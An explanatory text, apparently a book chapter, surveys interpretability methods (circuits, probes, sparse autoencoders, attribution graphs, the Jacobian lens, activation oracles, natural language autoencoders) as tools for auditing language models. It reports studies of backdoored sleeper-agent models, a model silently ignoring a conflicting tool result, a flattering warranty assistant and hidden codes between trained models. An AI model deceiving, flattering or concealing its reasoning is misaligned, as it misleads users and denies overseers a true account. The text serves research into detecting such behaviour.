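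The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 14, adding 1 to *a* turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, about 44.6 degrees. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the result, as the task requires.

The network stores sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves. Its first weights convert *a* and *b* into these values, and the attention heads and MLP combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

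$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights then give every candidate answer *c* the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the hand for 50 points to 70.1 degrees (cosine 0.34, sine 0.94) and the hand for 80 to 328.1 degrees (cosine 0.85, sine −0.53). The identities give

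$$\cos(w(a+b)) = 0.34 \times 0.85 - 0.94 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.79$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = 0.94 \times 0.85 + 0.34 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.62$$

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of the hand for 17. The candidate 17 therefore scores 0.79² + 0.62², which would be exactly 1 without rounding.

One frequency would not reliably identify the correct answer. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, while the correct answer 17 scores 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

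Nanda and colleagues first suspected this algorithm because they saw regular waves throughout the weights and activations. To confirm it, they ablated parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training minimises. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the model's output slightly worse.

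They also looked at what the MLP passes to the output. According to the explanation, only ten directions should matter there, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, so the rest of the network could not replace them.

In another experiment, they replaced the real outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with the explanation's formula for each, a short expression in sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

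This understanding of the network is nearly complete, but the five waves account for only 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 79 neurons fit the formulas less well. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers could check every possible input, the task had one exact answer, and the mathematics they needed already existed. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual work. The result also may not apply to other networks, even ones that do the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that other researchers found networks that do modular addition by a different method, nicknamed the "pizza" algorithm, and some that run several imperfect copies at once.

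### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit in it as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

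They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where the internal states responded to interventions as one of the algorithms required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. They trained many networks, and the circuit method never produced exactly one reading for any of them. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

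XOR is especially easy to explain in many different ways because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added. By contrast, the rotation formula had to match 113 output scores on each of 12,769 inputs. Running a circuit alone also tests only whether it can perform the task, and the completeness test would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which may be a good sign for models that do thousands of things, but larger networks had more. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they do.

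Evidence is mixed on whether a behaviour in a real language model has only one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits both reproduce a behaviour but share few connections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large models. Its experiments tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

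These results show that faithfulness alone cannot establish that a circuit is the only one that explains a behaviour. They don't rule out narrower causal claims. If ablating an attention head reliably stops the flattery, then the flattery depends on that head under that intervention, no matter how many possible circuits include it.

Many researchers would add that an explanation only has to be useful. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists accept both. The name circuit has gaps, but Wang and colleagues used it to predict a weakness in the model. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they reasoned that repeating both names should confuse the model. When they added a sentence about Mary in the middle, the model's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of cases to 23%. An extra sentence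 about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

The practical reply works as long as the rival explanations give the same predictions in the cases that matter. If two circuits fit every tested conversation but give different predictions for the next one, the researcher can't tell which is right, just as a tester can't tell apart two models with the same test record. But the researcher can also try further interventions, which may distinguish the two circuits.

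### Components that take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started copying the name instead, and the researchers identified eight of these backups. Some had behaved quite differently beforehand. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, made the model able to work with parts missing, but they did not test this.

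The MLPs were similarly redundant. The model still performed well after the removal of any single MLP past the first layer, but it could not do the task after the removal of all of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes related findings in the much larger Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer at the same time.

Because of this redundancy, researchers cannot conclude that a component did nothing just because removing it changed nothing. The redundancy weakens the explanation itself but does not refute it. The name movers do supply the name in the intact model. Patching the direct route from each head to the output showed this, because the backups cannot respond along that route. The researchers added the backups to the circuit once they knew about them, but the large gaps that remained in the completeness test suggest that they missed others. A developer who removes a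 circuit to disable an unwanted behaviour may remove the wrong components, even if the circuit correctly explains how the model normally works.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A feature can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to try to identify which marked words had activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

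The last result suggests that features can come from the text rather than from training. A random network still responds to "kettle" consistently, so an autoencoder can find a "kettle" feature in it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained models, features covered a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features mostly responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

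The control therefore shows that an easily readable feature is not, by itself, evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues say they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they note that earlier researchers saw clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer transformers and in chess models. Explanations that rest on ablation are much safer, because a random network cannot add or complete sentences, so ablation has no such ability to destroy.

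Interventions on features also need controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through its features, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. If autoencoders with largely random parts support edits as well as fully trained ones do, a successful edit doesn't show that the model itself uses the learned features.

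### Concepts without names

Networks may also use concepts for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept allows for this, and they note that most research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand. This biases what gets explained. If a circuit runs through one nameable feature and ten obscure ones, the published account may well describe only the nameable one.

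A causal claim about a feature can be true even if nobody can say what the feature represents. Researchers can locate such a feature, record what activates it, ablate it and predict the effect. Sometimes they can also describe it later. Nanda and colleagues studied a model that does addition using the cosine of an angle that increases by 44.6 degrees per step. People don't add this way, but the researchers could describe the feature exactly because mathematicians had long since worked out the theory of waves. It is unknown whether every important feature of a large model has such a description. Where none exists, an auditor might be able to show that a feature drives a suspicious reply, and switch it off, without being able to say whether it has anything to do with deception.

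## How the internals of large models are read

Researchers have several ways to describe a large model's activations in words. The simplest is a linear probe, which tests for one property chosen in advance. The most expressive is a natural language autoencoder, which generates a few paragraphs about an activation without researchers having to specify what to look for. Output from the more expressive tools is easier to read, but it can also contain more claims that have no basis in the activation.

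### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in one activation vector *h* and outputs a single score,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where *w* is a direction in the space of activations and *b* shifts the threshold. To build one for the warranty assistant, a researcher could record activations from several hundred customer messages, label each message as certain (*y* = 1) or tentative (*y* = 0), and choose *w* and *b* to minimise

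$$-\sum_j \Big[\,y_j \ln \sigma(s_j) + (1-y_j)\ln\big(1-\sigma(s_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here σ converts a score into a probability, so the loss is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. A simpler method that often works about as well is to average the activations for each label and use the difference between the two averages as *w*. The finished probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the vector, so it is practical to run on every token.

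In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the cruder recipe on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They needed no examples of the backdoor in action. They wrote a short exchange in which a user asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, ended it once with "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference in activations as their direction. The resulting probe could tell when a model was about to act on its backdoor, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.)

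This is a striking result for such a simple tool, but researchers had planted these backdoors. Training a model to switch its behaviour on a trigger may make the switch unusually easy to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that a model that became deceptive on its own might look different inside.

A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 99% of bad replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million replies, it flags 99 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

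The more basic problem is that a probe finds whatever separates the labelled examples. If the certain customers in the sample also wrote longer messages, the probe may measure length. A flexible probe can also learn to work out the property itself, so researchers sometimes fit the same kind of probe to random labels and check that it does much worse. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. They warn that such findings need careful interpretation, since the model may never use the information.

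### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody has to think of a probe's question first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. It takes in an activation *h*, converts it into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of the matrix *W_d* is one feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In the classic version, training minimises

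$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Without the second, the autoencoder could rebuild activations by mixing thousands of meaningless directions.

The penalty also introduces a bias. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength α, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. The best value of *f* then minimises (α − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives

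$$f = \max\!\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 comes out as 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still discard the weak ones.

The list of strengths has no labels, so a researcher, or more often a language model, looks at the passages that activate a feature most and proposes a name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary never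 activated in a large sample of text.

A feature may fail to respond to some examples of the concept it is named after. Suppose a dictionary contains one feature for kettles and another for kitchen appliances in general. Training penalises using both for the word "kettle" more than using one, so the kettle feature may absorb the general one. The appliance feature then responds to toasters and blenders but not to kettles, and anyone who uses it to find conversations about appliances will miss one about a broken kettle. Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. A sensible-looking name is also weak evidence that the model uses the feature, because the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov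 and colleagues scored nearly as well for readability as trained ones.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder is a similar network that takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. Its loss has the same form as the autoencoder's, with the MLP's output in place of *h* in the first term. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers.

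Researchers can then run a prompt with the transcoders standing in for the MLPs, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. This makes the input to any feature *t* a plain sum,

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + e_t$$

where *a_s* is the strength of an earlier feature *s*, *w* is the strength of the connection between the two, and *e_t* collects constants and whatever the transcoders got wrong. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the terms of these sums as edges. Researchers drop the small edges and read what is left.

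*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In a variant graph built from sparse autoencoder features, features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the model had called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" appeared on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but attention gave the earlier result more weight, so the model repeated the answer it had worked out itself.

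This explains where 491 came from, but not why the attention heads gave it more weight. Graphs that hold the attention pattern fixed cannot show how that pattern formed.

Transcoder errors also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. Researchers add the errors back so that the graph matches the real model on the prompt being studied, but the error nodes have no interpretation, and much of an answer may depend on them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that without the errors, the model with transcoders had the same most likely next token as the original in around half of cases. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the graphs describe a substitute for the model, they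 also had to test what they inferred from the graphs by changing features in the original model.

### The Jacobian lens

A language model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix *W_U* to score every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this step to vectors from earlier layers to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. It works well in layers near the end of the network but poorly in earlier ones, where the model represents the same information differently.

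Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They first calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final-layer vector, both at that position and at every later position *t′*. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

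$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\; t \le t'} \; \frac{\partial h_L(x, t')}{\partial h_\ell(x, t)}$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *L* is the last layer.

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The J-lens outputs a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to mention something from how it uses that thing in one particular prompt. The J-lens has no training objective, whereas a related method, the tuned lens, uses matrices trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

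The paper's simplest example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activations' "spider" component for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

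Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

The lens can express only a small part of an activation, never more than 10% of the variance, but that part has a large effect on the answers to questions like these. Gurnee and colleagues represented each middle step by a method that did not use the lens, then split that representation into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the part the lens can express.

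Other computations bypass this part. In one test, a model was given a passage in Spanish, and its internal representation of "Spanish" was swapped for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If an assistant's flattery is similarly automatic, the lens might show nothing unusual while it flatters.

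Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace described by a theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities with the human case in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The accuracy of the lens does not depend on whether the comparison holds.

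The lens has one direction per token, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and may miss a concept with no short name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer expressions. The lens also outputs a flat list, which can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Yan, Ding and colleagues analysed the mathematics of the lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) and concluded that it amounts to short-range predictions of a few concepts, so it may be a poor guide to anything the model will only mention much later.

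In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a forum post, attributes this to errors that build up as the calculation passes back through many layers. It presents a revised lens that reduces these errors by treating some troublesome terms as constants. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the revised lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 14. The revised lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested.

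Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a further refinement, the J++ lens. Because some positions add very noisy derivatives to the average, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. With the revised calculation and a filter for spurious tokens, the J++ lens identified unstated middle steps more reliably than either earlier version. They describe this result as preliminary.

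*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, another forum post, found that the plain logit lens did better than the J-lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The test averaged over at most 150 text sequences, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, but going from 30 sequences to 150 barely changed the result. The J-lens may suit larger models better. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they do not know how the structure the lens reads depends on model size.

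### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations together with a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They write a question with a placeholder token for each activation, and add the activation to the oracle's own residual stream at that position, near the start of the network. If *h* is what the oracle would have had there and *v* is the activation under study, the new value is

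$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same relative size, whichever layer it came from.

The oracle then learns by supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it was told to take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in many the oracle must supply the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

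All of these answers appear in a text or follow from one, but auditors want to know things that no text in front of them contains. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a particular word without ever saying it. Given activations from prompts that did not mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals.

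In another test, they fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Some of the failures may have occurred because the facts were only loosely present in the activations. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly, but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

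When an oracle has little information, it usually answers anyway, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10 percentage points. When asked about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently described how memorable brand names are.

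The wording of a question can suggest its answer. If a user asks an oracle whether the assistant thinks the customer is wrong, the oracle could give a plausible reply from the wording alone, and the user could not easily tell that reply from one based on the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does without a question. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser takes in one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and outputs a vector, which should match the original activation. For an activation *h*, a description *z* and a reconstructor AR, training minimises the average squared error,

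$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\Big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

in which *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

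Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both halves on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its original style. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training as the last. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

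Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA's description causally by editing it. When asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended it with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to that activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the rhyme became "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

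The researchers may simply have pushed the model towards the word "mouse". Another experiment is less open to this objection. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave one, although the user had asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit named no number. The setting was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

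### Hidden codes and false claims

Because the two halves of an NLA train together, they could develop a private code, using word choice or order to carry information that no human reader would notice. In early runs without the summary stage, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but that also removes ordinary information.

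These checks make it unlikely that the wording hides a code, but they do not show that the descriptions are true. If two friends always call a certain red house "the blue house", one can use that name to send the other there, and the directions would work just as well in French. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection to the whole method, arguing that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but that a false description can contain enough too.

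False claims are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used another language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the activation came from. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example, from an NLA for Qwen, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was stating somebody's real name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

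The gist of such descriptions is much more reliable than the details. A judge that saw only the descriptions could answer 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as the topic, tense or sentiment of the hidden text. Some of the unsupported claims, though not the three invented names, are also probably true. If the model expects the next sentence to mention a refund, a description that mentions a refund is true of the activation, but a judge comparing it with the text so far will mark it as unsupported.

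It is disputed whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also identify a weakness in the objective. Activations are scaled to length 1, so for a given description *z* the lowest achievable error is

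$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where μ(*z*) is the average of all the activations that the description could fit. Imagine that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, just as the average of all four is, so the description earns no reward. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to cleaning up a noisy copy of the activation with the description's help, which does reward this kind of partial information. The change kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

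Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used another model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that it refuted. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. The remedy also works only on claims about the text, whereas NLAs are used to learn what the text does not reveal.

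There is some evidence that NLAs can bring out information that a model has but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's first language was. For nearly every wording of the question, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

They had less success with a question much closer to the case of the flattering assistant. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, and then one in which it marked a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether an NLA description could show that the square had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, whatever changes they made to the design. They suggest that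 activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a description of the warranty assistant's activations might show that it had detected the customer's certainty, but not whether it would have told a less certain customer the truth.

More training reduced some of their scores, including those for dating books, while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbaliser is itself a black box and could infer things the activation does not contain. Even a true claim about an activation may describe something the model does not go on to use, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates whether a claim is true of the activation from whether it describes the computation that follows.

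Users can still sort true claims from false ones to some extent. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting one damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Neither test is reliable for a single claim. Anthropic advises reading for recurring themes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), and says it tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

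The compute required limits how much anyone can read this way. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter open model took 16 high-end chips a day and a half. Describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe could cover the same transcript with very little compute, but only if someone knew what to look for.

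| Tool | Kind of claim it supports | Main known error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | This activation contains information about a property chosen in advance | Measures something that merely accompanies the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | These learned features are active here | Misses weak or absorbed features; names can mislead |
| Attribution graph | These features contributed to this answer on this prompt | Leaves error nodes and the choice of attention unexplained |
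| Jacobian lens | The model is ready to mention these words | Misses automatic processing and concepts without a short name |
| Activation oracle | The answer to this question is probably such-and-such | Guesses confidently, with cues from the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | These themes are present in the activation | Invents specific details |

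## How much of a large model is understood

Published estimates of how much researchers understand about large language models range from less than 0.01% to more than 90%. Some of this gap reflects disagreement, but much of it comes from counting different things.

### Four measures

Papers on sparse autoencoders and similar tools usually report how much of the variance in a model's activations the tool can reconstruct. For Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, this was at least 65%, and the natural language autoencoders of 2026 reached 60% to 80%. A high figure can still leave out the part that matters. Suppose one of the warranty assistant's activations combines three features whose directions are at right angles: the product and the topic, each with strength 10, and the customer's certainty, with strength 1. A reconstruction without the customer's certainty keeps

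$$\frac{10^2 + 10^2}{10^2 + 10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{200}{201} \approx 99.5\%$$

of the activation's squared length, but nobody could use it to explain the flattery. The opposite also happens: the Jacobian lens can express only a small part of an activation, but that part has a large effect on the model's answers.

Researchers can also run the model on the reconstructed activations to see how well it still works. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget, so the autoencoder had missed whatever GPT-4 gained from the other 90%.

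A less formal measure is how often researchers find an explanation that satisfies them. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs did this for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure depends on which prompts they chose and how easily they were satisfied. It is also dated, as are the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because their developers have long since replaced all three models.

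The strictest measure of how well a model is understood is the share of its behaviour that someone can predict from its mechanism, which is close to how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding. The recent figures closest to this measure are for single neurons, and they are surprisingly high.

### The case that neurons are readable

Under the superposition hypothesis, each neuron may mix unrelated features, so studying neurons individually is mostly a waste of time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that this picture is wrong. He co-authored *Zoom In*, which contains some of the evidence he now rejects.

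In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the vision network InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published example. The most famous neuron in the same network that seemed to mix unrelated concepts responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

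Cammarata also trained new networks of the same size as InceptionV1 on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new networks' last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will mix more unrelated things together, but the smaller versions had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. These experiments are better evidence than the rereading of old examples, though they come from image recognition.

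For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can output both negative and positive numbers, so the audit counts each neuron's two directions, or poles, separately. By its estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The 2023 figures were much lower. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. He credits the improvement to both better tools and newer models.

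These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and regards the neuron as having a single job with offshoots. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two unrelated jobs. People can also mistake unrelated jobs for one, because with enough imagination they can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise, and says it changes with how many weak activations one includes.

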